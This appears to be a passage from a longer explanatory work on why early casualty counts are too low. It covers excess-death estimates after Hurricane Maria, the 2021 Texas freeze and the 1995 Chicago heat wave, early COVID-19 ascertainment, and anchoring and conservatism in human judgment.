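The cause of death on a certificate is usually stated by a physician, medical examiner or coroner. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) summarises guidance from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, on when certifiers can attribute a death to a hurricane. They can do so if the storm's own forces caused the death directly, as with flying debris, or if it resulted indirectly from unsafe conditions afterwards, including the loss of medical care, as when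 an oxygen machine fails.

Indirect deaths are easy to miss because they look like ordinary ones. Julius Gonzales, aged 80, drove to a dialysis appointment on 15 February 2021, during a severe freeze in Texas, and found the clinic closed because it had no power. His home had no power either, and he died there early the next morning. His death certificate listed cardiovascular disease as the cause, according to BuzzFeed News. The county's chief medical examiner, Stephen Pustilnik, said nobody had told his investigators about these circumstances, and that he would have counted the death as storm-related if they had known.

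Examiners often can't get the missing facts from the body. Hypothermia is hard to confirm unless someone took the patient's temperature before death, and only about 7 percent of US deaths attributed to cardiovascular disease are confirmed by autopsy. Only about a dozen of Texas's 254 counties have their own medical examiner's office. In the other counties, elected officials who need no medical training confirm the cause of death, and the county pays for each examination it requests.

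When Hurricane María struck Puerto Rico in 2017, the island's forensic institute had to confirm every disaster death, so either the body had to reach San Juan or an examiner had to travel to it, and the roads were badly damaged. *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*, a report by George Washington University's Milken Institute School of Public Health, found that most physicians had no formal training in completing death certificates. Some were reluctant to attribute a death to a hurricane because the judgment seemed subjective and they feared legal liability.

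### Counting without certificates

Researchers can avoid the problem of attribution by comparing the total number of deaths with the number they would normally expect:

excess deaths = deaths observed in a period − deaths expected without the disaster

If a town expects 100 deaths in a month and has 130 in the month of a storm, there are 30 excess deaths, regardless of the causes recorded on the death certificates. This is a net figure, so deaths the storm prevented, for example by keeping drivers off the roads, reduce it.

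The expected number, or baseline, might be the figure for the same month a year earlier, an average of the preceding weeks, or an estimate from a model fitted to several years of deaths. Because deaths vary by chance, researchers report the excess as a range. If the town recorded 130 deaths and could plausibly have had between 85 and 115 without the disaster, the excess is between 15 and 45.

That interval is reliable only if the baseline is accurate. If a fifth of the townspeople had fled before the storm, the expected number of deaths would be about 80 and the excess about 50, which is outside the interval.

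### Hurricane Maria, 2017

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, two weeks after Hurricane Irma damaged the island. By the end of the year, the average household had gone 84 days without electricity. The official death toll reached 64 in early December.

By then, independent estimates were much higher. The New York Times estimated 1,052 excess deaths up to the end of October, and the academics Santos-Lozada and Howard estimated 1,218. The government therefore had good reason to doubt its figure by December. It ordered a review, but it also stopped sharing death data with the public. Later studies produced similar estimates. In *Causes of Excess Deaths in Puerto Rico After Hurricane Maria*, Cruz-Cano and Mead (2019) estimated 1,205 for September and October, and the George Washington team estimated 1,271.

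Kishore and colleagues, a team led from Harvard, got around the missing data by asking people directly. In January and February 2018, interviewers visited 3,299 randomly chosen households with 9,522 members and asked who had died in 2017. The households reported 18 deaths before the hurricane and 38 in the 102 days from landfall to the end of the year. The team calculated the later death rate as follows:

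38 deaths ÷ (9,504 people × 102/365 of a year) = 14.3 deaths per 1,000 people a year

The official rate for the same period in 2016 was about 8.8. Applying the difference to the whole island gave an estimate of 4,645 excess deaths, with a 95 percent interval of 793 to 8,498.

The interval is so wide because the sample contained few deaths. At the 2016 death rate, the sample would have had about 23 deaths after the hurricane instead of 38, so the estimate depends on about 15 extra deaths, each representing more than 300 across the island. In Harvard FXB Center's *Hurricane Maria Mortality Study FAQ* (2018), the researchers wrote, "We do not know exactly how many people died." But in their paper they had said that the toll was more than 70 times the official one, a claim that relied too heavily on the midpoint of the interval. The survey did not show that 4,645 people had died, but it showed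 convincingly that the official count of 64 was too low, since even the bottom of the interval is 12 times higher.

The survey also had a problem that its interval does not reflect. In *Detailed Discussion*, Kane applied the same method to the months before the hurricane and got 2.6 deaths per 1,000 people a year, compared with the official rate of 8.3. The survey had evidently missed many of the earlier deaths. One known cause is that nobody is left to report a death in a one-person household. Adjusting for this raised the team's estimate from 4,645 to 5,740. The original estimate is too low if the survey also missed deaths after the hurricane, but too high if families misremembered some earlier deaths as having happened after it.

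Surveys let researchers ask families what happened, which death registries do not. Families attributed about a third of the deaths after the hurricane to delayed or interrupted medical care, though the researchers could not check this. *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure* found no significant change in the death rate of dialysis patients, some of whom had moved to the mainland for treatment. Dialysis patients are a small group, so this result does not refute the families' accounts, but it shows that disrupted care did not raise death rates in every vulnerable group.

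The governor commissioned the George Washington study, whose researchers had access to the death registry. They modelled deaths from July 2010 to August 2017 by age, sex, season and the level of development of each municipality, then used the model to predict deaths from September 2017 to February 2018. The registry recorded 16,608 deaths in those six months, 2,975 more than the 13,633 the model predicted (95 percent interval 2,658 to 3,290).

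On 28 August 2018 the government adopted 2,975 as the official toll (The GW Hatchet, 2018). This was about 46 times the previous toll of 64. The first official count was lower than 64 and rose as new certifications came in, so the revision factor from that first count was even larger.

The figures 2,975 and 4,645, which are often compared, cover different periods. For September to December, the George Washington estimate was 2,098, well inside the Harvard interval. The registry-based estimate is much more precise because it uses every recorded death on the island, but the registry can't show which of the 16,608 people would otherwise have lived. The monthly totals also include the first 19 days of September, before Maria arrived.

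The estimate depends heavily on how many people were still on the island. *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria* (Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of the study, estimates 1,191 excess deaths, with an interval of 836 to 1,544, if the population had followed earlier census trends. The 2,975 figure accounts for people who left after the hurricane, which lowers the number of expected deaths. The intervals for the two estimates do not overlap, so the choice of baseline affects the estimate far more than the chance variation they describe.

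The researchers were right to allow for migration, but they may have allowed too much. Their adjustment cut expected deaths by about 12 percent, from 15,417 to 13,633, although the population was only about 8 percent smaller by February. In the Harvard survey, people who left their households because of the hurricane were mostly young, so expected deaths should have fallen by less than the population did. On the other hand, *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, a 2025 study, cites a review of the competing estimates that favoured 3,000 to 3,500 deaths once migration was included. A count of deaths on the island also leaves out evacuees who died elsewhere. Medical Xpress' *Study shows higher death toll* (2022) describes a study of deaths among Puerto Ricans on the mainland after the storm.

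### The Texas freeze, 2021

In February 2021, during the coldest weather many Texans had known, more than two-thirds of them lost power, for an average of 42 hours. The state health department counted a death only when a medical certifier had verified its link to the storm (Texas DSHS, 2021). It found cases through special forms from certifiers, death certificates, and informal reports that it then checked.

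Texas's count of deaths from the February winter storm was 151 in May, rose to 210, and ended at 246 in a final report on 31 December. Of those deaths, 148 were direct, 92 indirect and 6 possibly related, according to The Texas Tribune (2022). Community Impact (2022) reports that 22 of the 36 deaths added in the final report were in Dallas County, one of the state's largest. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas DSHS reports higher death toll from February winter storm* gives the county's final total as 22, so the state had apparently counted no deaths there until ten months after the storm.

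BuzzFeed News (2021) published an excess-death estimate in May, along with its data and code. Its model predicted weekly deaths from the trend and seasonal pattern of 2015 to 2019. The analysts then subtracted deaths certified as due to COVID-19, because the disease was still raising total deaths. For the week ending 20 February, they estimated 702 excess deaths, with a range of 426 to 978.

Any COVID-19 deaths that certifiers missed would wrongly appear as storm deaths, but that error would probably have been spread over many weeks, and these deaths rose sharply in a single week. Deaths did not rise similarly in neighbouring states that had the cold without such long power cuts. The causes on the death certificates are also consistent with an undercount of storm deaths. Deaths from heart disease rose by more than 200 that week, whereas the state's final count included only 25 deaths from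 existing illnesses that the storm had made worse, according to Insurance Journal's *Texas Officials Revise Death Count of 2021 Winter Storm to 246* (2022).

The estimate of about 700 is therefore credible, although its range is wide. It covers only one week, while the state's count of 246 includes deaths up to June, so the real gap may be larger than the difference between these figures.

Excess deaths would be a poor measure of a smaller disaster in a state as large as Texas. The range extends 276 deaths either side of the estimate, so if the storm had killed exactly 246 people that week, the analysts could not have ruled out chance. When they applied a similar method to Hurricane Harvey, which killed about 100 people in Texas in 2017, they found no clear sign of excess deaths, so the individual count was the better evidence for that storm.

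The health department did not answer BuzzFeed News' questions about the estimate or say whether it would investigate, and the governor's press secretary did not address the higher toll. The final report counted only verified deaths. Jeffrey Barnard, the chief medical examiner of Dallas County, said it was no surprise that the true total was higher, but "I just don't know how much higher". The omissions also affected families, who could not claim federal help with funeral costs unless officials had tied the death to the storm.

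### The Chicago heat wave, 1995

In July 1995 Chicago reached 40°C, and the heat index, which combines temperature and humidity, peaked at 48°C. Edmund Donoghue, the medical examiner for Cook County, classed a death as heat-related if it met any one of three criteria, which CDC's *Heat-Related Mortality* sets out:

- The person's body temperature was at least 40.6°C at or just after death.
- There was substantial evidence that heat had contributed, such as a hot room with closed windows and no air conditioning.
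- The body had decomposed, there was no sign of another cause, and someone had last seen the person alive during the heat wave.

By 27 July Donoghue's office had certified 465 such deaths. Its previous record was 77, in 1988.

Mayor Richard M. Daley disputed the count, saying "You can't put everything as heat-related," according to IPS's *Chicago Heat Wave Raises Temperature for Changes* (1995). Donoghue replied that his office might be counting too few. The mayor's medical officer called the definition "too liberal" and suggested that more than 100 of those counted would have died anyway, as Jeffreys reported in *Dead hot in the windy city*.

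The death toll depended heavily on how a heat death was defined. BMJ's *Hundreds die in US as temperatures reach 41(degree)C* (1995) reports that only 45 of the first 436 deaths were due to heat stroke. In the rest, heat had contributed to a death from another cause. A city that counted only heat stroke would have announced about a tenth of Donoghue's total, though both figures could have been accurate by their own definitions.

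The United States had no standard definition of a heat-related death at the time. The strictest one in use required a high body temperature at death and no other reasonable explanation, which excluded anyone whose temperature was not taken in time. At the other extreme, an official could count every death during a heat wave, including people who would have died anyway. Donoghue's criteria fell between the two. His office had used them since 1978, so a change in definition could not explain the jump from 77 to 465.

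Daley's complaint also contained a claim that researchers could test, that Donoghue was counting ordinary deaths as heat deaths. If he had done this on a large scale, his total should have been higher than the number of excess deaths. Whitman, Good and colleagues (1997), in *Mortality in Chicago attributed to the July 1995 heat wave*, found the opposite:

| Period in 1995 | Expected deaths | Excess deaths | Deaths certified as heat-related |
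|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 20 July | 504 | 739 | 485 |
| All of July | 2,232 | 696 | 514 |

Donoghue co-wrote the paper, so it was not an independent check on his work. But CDC investigators also concluded that he had not overestimated the toll, and the City of Chicago later used the figure of 739 in its report on climate and health. *Heat-related deaths during the July 1995 heat wave in Chicago* (Semenza, Rubin and colleagues, 1996) found that people whose deaths were attributed to cardiovascular causes had risk factors similar to those of certified heat victims, which suggests that some of them were heat victims too.

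### Deaths brought forward by days or weeks

The excess was smaller for all of July than for its worst week because there were 43 fewer deaths than expected on the other days. Some of this was chance, but some people who died in the heat would probably have died later that month anyway. Researchers call these *displaced deaths*. If a heat wave causes 100 extra deaths in a week and there are 25 fewer deaths than usual over the next month, 25 of the 100 were probably displaced.

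Estimating displacement therefore requires a longer window. Kaiser, Le Tertre and colleagues (2007), in *The Effect of the 1995 Heat Wave in Chicago*, examined 50 days around the peak and estimated 692 excess deaths, of which 26 percent, or about 180, were displaced. The mayor's medical officer may have been right that more than 100 of the dead had little time left. But they still belong in the toll, because the heat determined when they died. About 500 other people lost more than a few weeks of life.

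The share of deaths that are displaced varies between events and methods. *The health effects of hotter summers and heat waves*, a British review, cites an estimate of under 10 percent for the 2003 heat wave in Paris and notes that researchers disagree about how to calculate displacement. Counts over short periods include all displaced deaths, so a one-week figure such as the 702 for Texas does not measure how much life each person lost.

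### Corrected errors and different questions

A higher toll corrects an error if a certifier who knew all the facts would have counted the extra deaths under the existing rule. Gonzales's death meets this test, by Pustilnik's own account. So does the death of Eula Piangenti, an 89-year-old in Galveston County whose oxygen supply failed for about 18 hours during the Texas freeze. Her certificate first listed heart failure as the cause. After a reporter described the circumstances, the medical examiner applied the same rule and changed the cause to exposure due to the storm.

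Other excess deaths can't pass this test, however much a certifier knows. Suppose 300 people have serious heart disease, and a week of freezing nights raises each person's risk of dying from 2 percent to 3 percent. On average, nine will die instead of six. The cold caused three deaths, but no examination could show which three. An estimate of excess deaths includes them, but adding them to a list of named victims would require guessing.

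Officials corrected the Texas count from 151 to 246 after finding more deaths that met the same rule. The gap between 246 and about 700 includes both missed cases and deaths that nobody could have identified individually. In Chicago, most of the difference between 45 and 465 came from different definitions of which deaths counted.

The increase from 64 to 2,975 in Puerto Rico also combined a correction with a change in what was counted, so the factor of 46 does not measure error in the way that the factor of 62 does for the Deepwater Horizon oil flow, where both figures estimated the same quantity. The figure of 64 may have been an accurate count of certified deaths, but it seriously underestimated how many people the hurricane had killed. The government had presented it as the hurricane's death toll, and CDC guidance already covered deaths from lost medical care.

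### Faster estimates

Whitman and colleagues thought that excess deaths were probably the better measure of a heat wave's effect, but that the estimates came too late to serve as a warning. A baseline model needs only data on past deaths, so it can be built before a disaster. Researchers later reused a model developed for Hurricane Maria to estimate excess deaths in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the George Washington team recommended continuous monitoring of deaths in Puerto Rico.

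Deaths take time to register, even when a model is ready. After Maria, the average delay between a death and its registration rose from 12 days to 17. Incomplete data can also be badly misleading. According to *Chicago*, an informal University of Virginia page, many bodies were still uncollected when early figures showed only 14 deaths in the city on 15 July 1995, which would have been a record low. Donoghue's office certified 162 heat deaths for that day.

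Recent research does not necessarily address this delay. The 2025 study of Maria appeared eight years after the hurricane, and *Modelling the excess mortality associated with heat waves in Hong Kong* covers heat waves from 2014 to 2023. Both can help us understand who is at risk, but neither produced its estimates during an emergency.

Officials can also publish suspected cases before certifiers finish reviewing them. After Oregon's deadly 2021 heat wave, an official named Phelps told E&E News that the state might have saved lives if the governor had said on television that the state was investigating 25 possible heat deaths and expected the number to rise.

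## Counts that lag behind growth: COVID-19 in early 2020

After Hurricane Maria, deaths took an average of 17 days to reach Puerto Rico's registry. The storm was over, and the number of people it had already killed did not change during that delay. In an epidemic, infections keep multiplying while cases are being reported. If they double every five days, a 17-day delay makes the count more than ten times too low, even if the reporting system eventually records every case.

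In early 2020, health authorities tracking COVID-19 had a delay of this kind and also missed most infections altogether.

### How two gaps multiply

The *ascertainment rate* is the share of true cases that the reporting system records. The delay is the time between an infection and its appearance in the count. As long as infections grow exponentially and both gaps stay constant:

true infections now = (reported cases ÷ ascertainment rate) × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

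Suppose a city has reported 800 cases, its ascertainment rate is 10 percent, the delay is 10 days, and infections double every 5 days:

(800 ÷ 0.10) × 2^(10 ÷ 5) = 8,000 × 4 = 32,000

In a hypothetical outbreak, officials have counted 800 cases, a tenth of the 8,000 people infected up to ten days ago. Infections have doubled twice since then, so the true total is now 32,000, or 40 times the count. An official who allowed for the missed cases but forgot the delay would estimate 8,000, a quarter of the true total.

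The five-day doubling time is realistic. *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* (Verity, Okell and colleagues, 2020) used a growth rate of 0.14 a day from early Chinese cases, which gives a doubling time of 0.693 ÷ 0.14, or about 5 days. The table shows how many times larger the true number is than the count when the delay is 10 days.

| Ascertainment rate | No growth | Doubling every 10 days | Doubling every 5 days | Doubling every 3 days |
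|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| 5% | 20 | 40 | 80 | 200 |

Early counts miss infections that already exist on the day of the count. Growth after that day is a separate problem. In mid-March 2020 the UK had reported 590 cases and 10 deaths. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that the true numbers were higher, and that people could not grasp how soon such small numbers would become very large. If cases double every five days, 590 cases become about 38,000 in a month.

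### Wuhan's 41 cases

By 16 January 2020, the authorities had confirmed 41 cases in Wuhan, China. Thailand and Japan had found three more in travellers from the city. In *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City*, Imai, Dorigatti and colleagues (2020) at Imperial College London used those three cases to estimate the true number in Wuhan.

About 3,301 passengers a day flew abroad from Wuhan's airport, which served 19 million people. The team assumed that 10 days passed between a person's infection and detection, so each infected person had 10 daily chances of flying abroad before anyone noticed the illness:

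10 × 3,301 ÷ 19,000,000 = about 1 in 576

If 1 case in 576 is detected abroad, three cases abroad imply about 1,700 in total. The published estimate was 1,723 cases (95 percent interval 427 to 4,471), or 42 times the confirmed count.

Three travellers are very little evidence, and some of the assumptions could have made the estimate too high. For example, sick people might have travelled abroad to seek treatment. But even when the team assumed only two exported cases, the lower end of the interval was 190, more than four times the confirmed count. The estimate also left out mild infections, because it covered only people ill enough to need hospital care. The exact figure was uncertain, but the team was right that Wuhan had substantially more cases than reported. The team recommended testing all hospital patients in the area with pneumonia or severe respiratory disease for the virus.

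Five days later the group's second report, also titled *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City* (2020), raised the estimate to 4,000 cases by 18 January, with a range of 1,000 to 9,700. It warned readers not to conclude that the outbreak had doubled in six days, because there were still very few exported cases and they were reported late.

The confirmed count was an even worse guide to growth. It rose tenfold in six days, reaching 440 by 22 January, according to *Report 2 update case estimates COVID-19*. If infections doubled every five days, they would have grown only about 2.3-fold in that time, so much of the rise probably came from finding people who were already ill.

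### The 86 percent that nobody recorded

In *Substantial undocumented infection facilitates the rapid dissemination of novel coronavirus (SARS-CoV-2)*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2020) estimated the ascertainment rate for the whole of China. They modelled documented and undocumented infections in 375 cities, using location data from an earlier holiday season to estimate travel between the cities. They then searched for the parameter values that best reproduced each city's reported cases.

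The best fit was that 14 percent of infections were recorded from 10 to 23 January, before the government restricted travel, with an interval of 10 to 18 percent. That left about 86 percent unrecorded. The infection rate among foreigners evacuated from Wuhan supported this result.

The study also shows that missed infections and delays in confirming cases multiply each other's effect on the count. The model estimated 16,829 infections in those two weeks, 21 times the 801 documented cases. An ascertainment rate of 14 percent accounts for a factor of about 7. The remaining factor of 3 probably reflects delay, since in the best fit it took nine days for a newly infectious person to become a confirmed case. The infection estimate is much less certain than the ascertainment rate, with an interval of 3,797 to 30,271.

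Each undocumented infection was only about half as contagious as a documented one, but there were so many that they caused most of the spread. Without transmission from undocumented infections, the model produced 79 percent fewer reported cases.

After 23 January the estimated ascertainment rate rose to 65 percent and the delay fell to six days. Li and colleagues advised caution about these later figures because control measures and people's willingness to seek care kept changing. An increase from 14 to 65 percent would make new reported cases rise more than fourfold even if new infections stayed the same, so a steep rise in a count may mean that testing has improved.

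### Testing rules in the United States

On 17 January the CDC began advising doctors to test people with a fever and symptoms of lower respiratory illness, but only if they had been to Wuhan or in close contact with a case. It later extended the travel rule to the rest of mainland China. On 12 February it added a footnote that allowed testing of people with severe unexplained respiratory illness and no known exposure, and on 28 February it moved this exception into the main criteria.

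Such rules make it hard to discover that a virus is spreading locally. McGovern, Stenger and colleagues (2021), in *Demographic, clinical, and epidemiologic characteristics of persons under investigation*, examined 544 people with test results from this period. Of the 420 whom doctors reported by 12 February, only 15 had no known link to travel or a case. All the confirmed infections in that group had such a link, but few people without one had been tested. Among the 124 people reported in the rest of February, 33 had no known link, of whom 12 tested positive. That share is somewhat inflated, because state laboratories that began testing on 28 February sent the CDC only their positive results.

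Perkins, Cavany and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating unobserved SARS-CoV-2 infections in the United States*, simulated the virus's spread in the United States up to 12 March, when the country had reported 1,514 locally acquired cases and 39 deaths among them. Their median estimate was 108,689 infections, about 72 times the reported cases. They also estimated that surveillance had detected fewer than 10 percent of symptomatic local infections for about a month. The detection rate fell through most of February because infections were growing faster than testing.

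The interval for the total ran from 1,023 to more than 14 million. The lower end is impossible because more cases than that had already been reported. It arose because the team fitted the model to deaths alone. The median is therefore a very rough guide, but 82.5 percent of the simulations had more than 10,000 infections.

Davis, Chinazzi and colleagues (2021), in *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave*, used a different model, based on worldwide travel. They estimated that by 8 March surveillance had detected about 9 in 1,000 infections in the United States and 35 in 1,000 in Europe. The undetected infections include those too recent to have been reported, so these figures already reflect the delay between infection and reporting. Using them as ascertainment rates in the formula would count that delay twice.

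### What stored samples and antibodies showed

Laboratories later tested samples they had kept from before anyone recognised local spread. *Evidence for Limited Early Spread of COVID-19 Within the United States* (Jorden, Rudman and colleagues, 2020) reports that, of about 11,000 respiratory samples from several parts of the country, none collected before 20 February tested positive. In the Seattle area, 0.6 percent of samples were positive in the week beginning 21 February and 1.6 percent the week after, though the first figure represents only eight people.

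Two residents of Santa Clara County, California, who had not recently travelled abroad, died of COVID-19 on 6 February and around 17 February, more than a week before the United States confirmed its first case without a travel link. *Molecular evidence of SARS-CoV-2 in New York before the first pandemic wave* reports traces of the virus in stored samples from late January, but without complete genomes nobody can tell whether those infections led to the city's outbreak in March.

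Exponential growth can reconcile these findings with an estimate of 100,000 infections by mid-March. If infections doubled every five days, they would have multiplied by 256 in the 40 days from 1 February to 12 March. About 425 infections at the start of February would have been enough to produce 109,000, and fewer would have been needed if travellers kept bringing in the virus. A few hundred infections in a country of more than 300 million could easily be absent from 11,000 samples.

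Based on stored samples from a large teaching hospital in Britain, *Retrospective screening of routine respiratory samples revealed undetected community transmission* reports that the virus was circulating widely in the community from early February and that this was missed because testing rules were restrictive.

Antibody surveys can find past infections that nobody tested for. Havers, Reed and colleagues (2020) examined 16,025 leftover blood samples from ten US areas between late March and mid-May. They estimated that infections were 6 to 24 times the reported cases, depending on the area. Johns Hopkins' *Seroprevalence of Antibodies to SARS-CoV-2 in 10 Sites in the United States*, a review of the survey, cautions that people having blood tests during a lockdown may not represent the population. They might have been seeking care for COVID-19, or they might have been frail and avoiding infection.

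The gap narrowed as testing expanded. A national survey from May to July, *Undiagnosed SARS-CoV-2 seropositivity during the first 6 months of the COVID-19 pandemic*, found 4.8 undiagnosed infections for each diagnosed one, meaning about 17 percent of infections had been diagnosed. By the end of 2020, reported cases were typically about a third of all infections in a state, according to *Using test positivity and reported case rates to estimate state-level COVID-19 prevalence*.

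Despite the large undercount, most people had not yet had the virus. Even in New York City, the spring survey found antibodies in only 6.9 percent of people. *Estimated SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence in the US as of September 2020* (Bajema, Wiegand and colleagues, 2020) found them in fewer than 10 percent of people in most of the country.

### Reported and excess deaths

Authorities also missed deaths, but by a much smaller factor. The World Health Organization (WHO) received reports of 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths for 2020 and 2021. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) used excess deaths to estimate a toll of 14.83 million, 2.74 times the reported number, with 4.47 million deaths in 2020 and 10.36 million in 2021. A separate study, *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates*,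 estimated a similar two-year total of about 15.9 million.

The factor is smaller than for infections partly because a death is harder to overlook than a mild illness. Delay also matters less over two years, since the last few weeks make up only a small part of the total.

The excess deaths behind the factor of 2.74 include people who died when health care broke down, as well as uncounted COVID-19 deaths. According to Down To Earth's *COVID-19* (2026), the WHO now attributes much of the 2021 gap to these indirect deaths, although underreporting was also important. The estimates also rest on sparse data in some regions. Only 100 countries had complete monthly death data, including just 6 of the 47 in the WHO's Africa region. Estimates could be wrong even with good data. Changing the baseline for Germany lowered its estimate from 195,000 excess deaths to 122,000.

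The WHO has since extended its estimates to 2023. Its *World Health Statistics 2026* estimates 22.1 million excess deaths over four years, compared with 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths.

### Why the virus could look too deadly

To gauge how dangerous the virus was, people often divided reported deaths by reported cases, which gives the *case fatality ratio*. An infected person's risk of dying is the *infection fatality ratio*, which divides all resulting deaths, including those still to come, by all infections. *Estimation of SARS-CoV-2 mortality during the early stages of an epidemic* (Hauser, Counotte and colleagues, 2020) describes how missed mild cases make the case fatality ratio too high, while deaths that have not happened yet make it too low.

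Suppose the city has 32,000 infections and 800 reported cases, and the virus kills 1 percent of the people it infects. If each death enters the records 25 days after infection, the recorded deaths come only from the 1,000 people who had been infected 25 days ago, so there are 10 recorded deaths. The case fatality ratio is 10 ÷ 800, or 1.25 percent. This is close to the true 1 percent only because unreported infections raise the ratio nearly as much as the delay in recording deaths lowers it.

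If new infections then stop, the missing reports eventually arrive. The city records 3,200 cases and 320 deaths in total, and its case fatality ratio rises to 10 percent even though the virus has not become deadlier.

In the Chinese data, some biases made the fatality ratio too low and others made it too high. By 11 February, China had reported 1,023 deaths, or 1.5 percent of the 70,117 cases in which symptoms had begun by then. Verity and colleagues estimated that deaths came an average of 17.8 days after symptoms began, and allowing for deaths still to come raised the ratio to 3.67 percent. Adjusting for missed cases and the ages of those infected lowered it to 1.38 percent, and including all infections lowered it to 0.66 percent, so correcting only for the delay had moved the ratio further from the final estimate.

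In Europe, missed cases had the larger effect by April, as the estimates from Hauser and colleagues show.

| Place and date in 2020 | Deaths per reported case | Estimated deaths per infection |
|---|---|---|
| Lombardy, 25 April | 17.8% | 1.4% |
| Spain, 16 April | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| Switzerland, 23 April | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| Austria, 14 April | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Hubei, 11 February | 2.4% | 2.9% |

Hubei, the province around Wuhan, is the exception. It had recorded 979 deaths, but the model predicted 2,450 among people already infected, so deaths missing from the count had a larger effect than missed cases. This result depends heavily on assuming that Hubei had detected every infection in people aged 80 or over. If it had missed some, there were more infections and the risk of death per infection was lower. Verity and colleagues used tests of people evacuated from Wuhan and estimated a risk of 0.66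 percent. This suggests that the model's 2.9 percent is too high, although the lower figure is for China as a whole.

Few cases were missed in the outbreak on the cruise ship Diamond Princess, because health workers tested everyone on board. In *Case-Fatality Risk Estimates for COVID-19 Calculated by Using a Lag Time*, Wilson, Kvalsvig and colleagues (2020) estimated a fatality risk of 0.6 percent there in early March, compared with 4.2 percent across 82 countries and territories. The ship's figure was still too low, as deaths were eventually reported for 10 of its 712 confirmed cases, or 1.4 percent. Cruise passengers, however, tend to be older than the general population.

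A single reporting gap can therefore make an epidemic's spread look too small and its lethality too high. In the invented city, where only one infection in ten is recorded, both figures are off by a factor of ten. The errors cancel when a forecaster uses both reported figures to predict deaths, because 10 percent of 3,200 cases is 320 deaths, the same as 1 percent of 32,000 infections. But a forecaster who corrects only the number of infections will predict 3,200 deaths, and one who corrects only the fatality rate will predict 32.

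## Cognitive and organisational causes of low first judgments

An epidemic count can be far too low even when its readers reason well, because many infections have not yet been reported. In other disasters, people had evidence for a higher figure but either didn't draw the conclusion or didn't pass it on. Psychologists and sociologists have proposed several explanations for this, but the evidence is uneven, and much of it comes from laboratories rather than emergencies.

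### Anchoring

*Anchoring* is the influence of a first number on later judgments. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel landed on 10 and 45 percent when it landed on 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

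An unfinished calculation can also act as an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate the product of 1 to 8. The median answer was 512 when the list began with 1 and 2,250 when it began with 8. The correct answer is 40,320. Students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little for the rest. Officials who have inspected only part of a disaster could also adjust too little for the part they haven't seen.

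*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which remained large after correction for publication bias. But the effect was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes two experiments in which participants saw the anchor chosen by a dice roll and were not influenced by it.

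In a replication reported in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), participants in 36 samples estimated four quantities, such as the height of Mount Everest, after reading either that the true value was above a very low number or that it was below a very high one. Estimates were lower in the low-number group by about 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations, and the effect was significant in every sample. The low numbers were true lower bounds, like the minimum flow rates officials published in the Gulf, so even a correctly labelled minimum may pull down people's best estimates.

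According to the LessWrong essay, following such a number can be reasonable because people expect it to be informative. An official estimate with good evidence should influence later ones. It becomes a problem when it influences them more than its evidence justifies, as an undocumented figure of 1,000 barrels a day easily could.

It is less clear how strongly anchoring affects experts under pressure. Mayer's *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* reports that some studies have found weaker effects in experts than in novices, while others have found similar or stronger ones. A meta-analysis of legal decisions by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues found an effect of 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group, according to Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*.

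*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025), which reports four experiments with 898 participants, found no evidence that haste strengthens anchoring by leaving people less time to adjust. In one of the experiments, however, people with a time limit answered fewer questions, at about the usual pace, and did not report feeling more hurried. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, with 1,968 participants, found that a heavier mental load strengthened anchoring, and people in control rooms work under a heavy load.

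In the Gulf, the official figure remained at 5,000 barrels a day for a month. Anchoring could explain this, but the figure would also have stayed the same if officials had not recalculated it. The official figure did not noticeably lower the estimates of the outside scientists who did recalculate it.

### Conservatism in updating

*Conservatism*, in this sense, means changing one's mind in the right direction but by too little. The standard experiment uses bags of coloured chips. Suppose a bag is equally likely to contain 70 percent red chips or 30 percent red chips, and the rest are blue. Someone draws 12 chips, returning each one to the bag, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds of a mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount:

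(7/3)^(8 − 4) = about 30 to 1, or 97 percent

In *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968), the psychologist Ward Edwards estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one should. In his example, a bag contains either 70 percent red chips and 30 percent blue or the reverse, and 12 random draws, with each chip put back, produce 8 red and 4 blue. The probability that the bag is mostly red is then 97 percent, but at Edwards's rate people would be only 66 to 84 percent sure. Edwards thought the main problem was that people understood each observation but combined them badly. The managers at Three Mile Island reasoned in much this way when they explained away each alarming instrument reading separately.

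Later work found that people update too little only when the evidence is strong. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, had already found that this conservatism decreased as each observation became less informative. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested 500 people on signals of 16 different strengths. People reacted too little to strong signals and too much to weak ones, and the switch came at signals that justified about 64 percent confidence. On the paper's fitted curve, people would be about 83 percent sure after a signal that justifies 90 percent confidence. Sports betting and stock options showed the same broad pattern.

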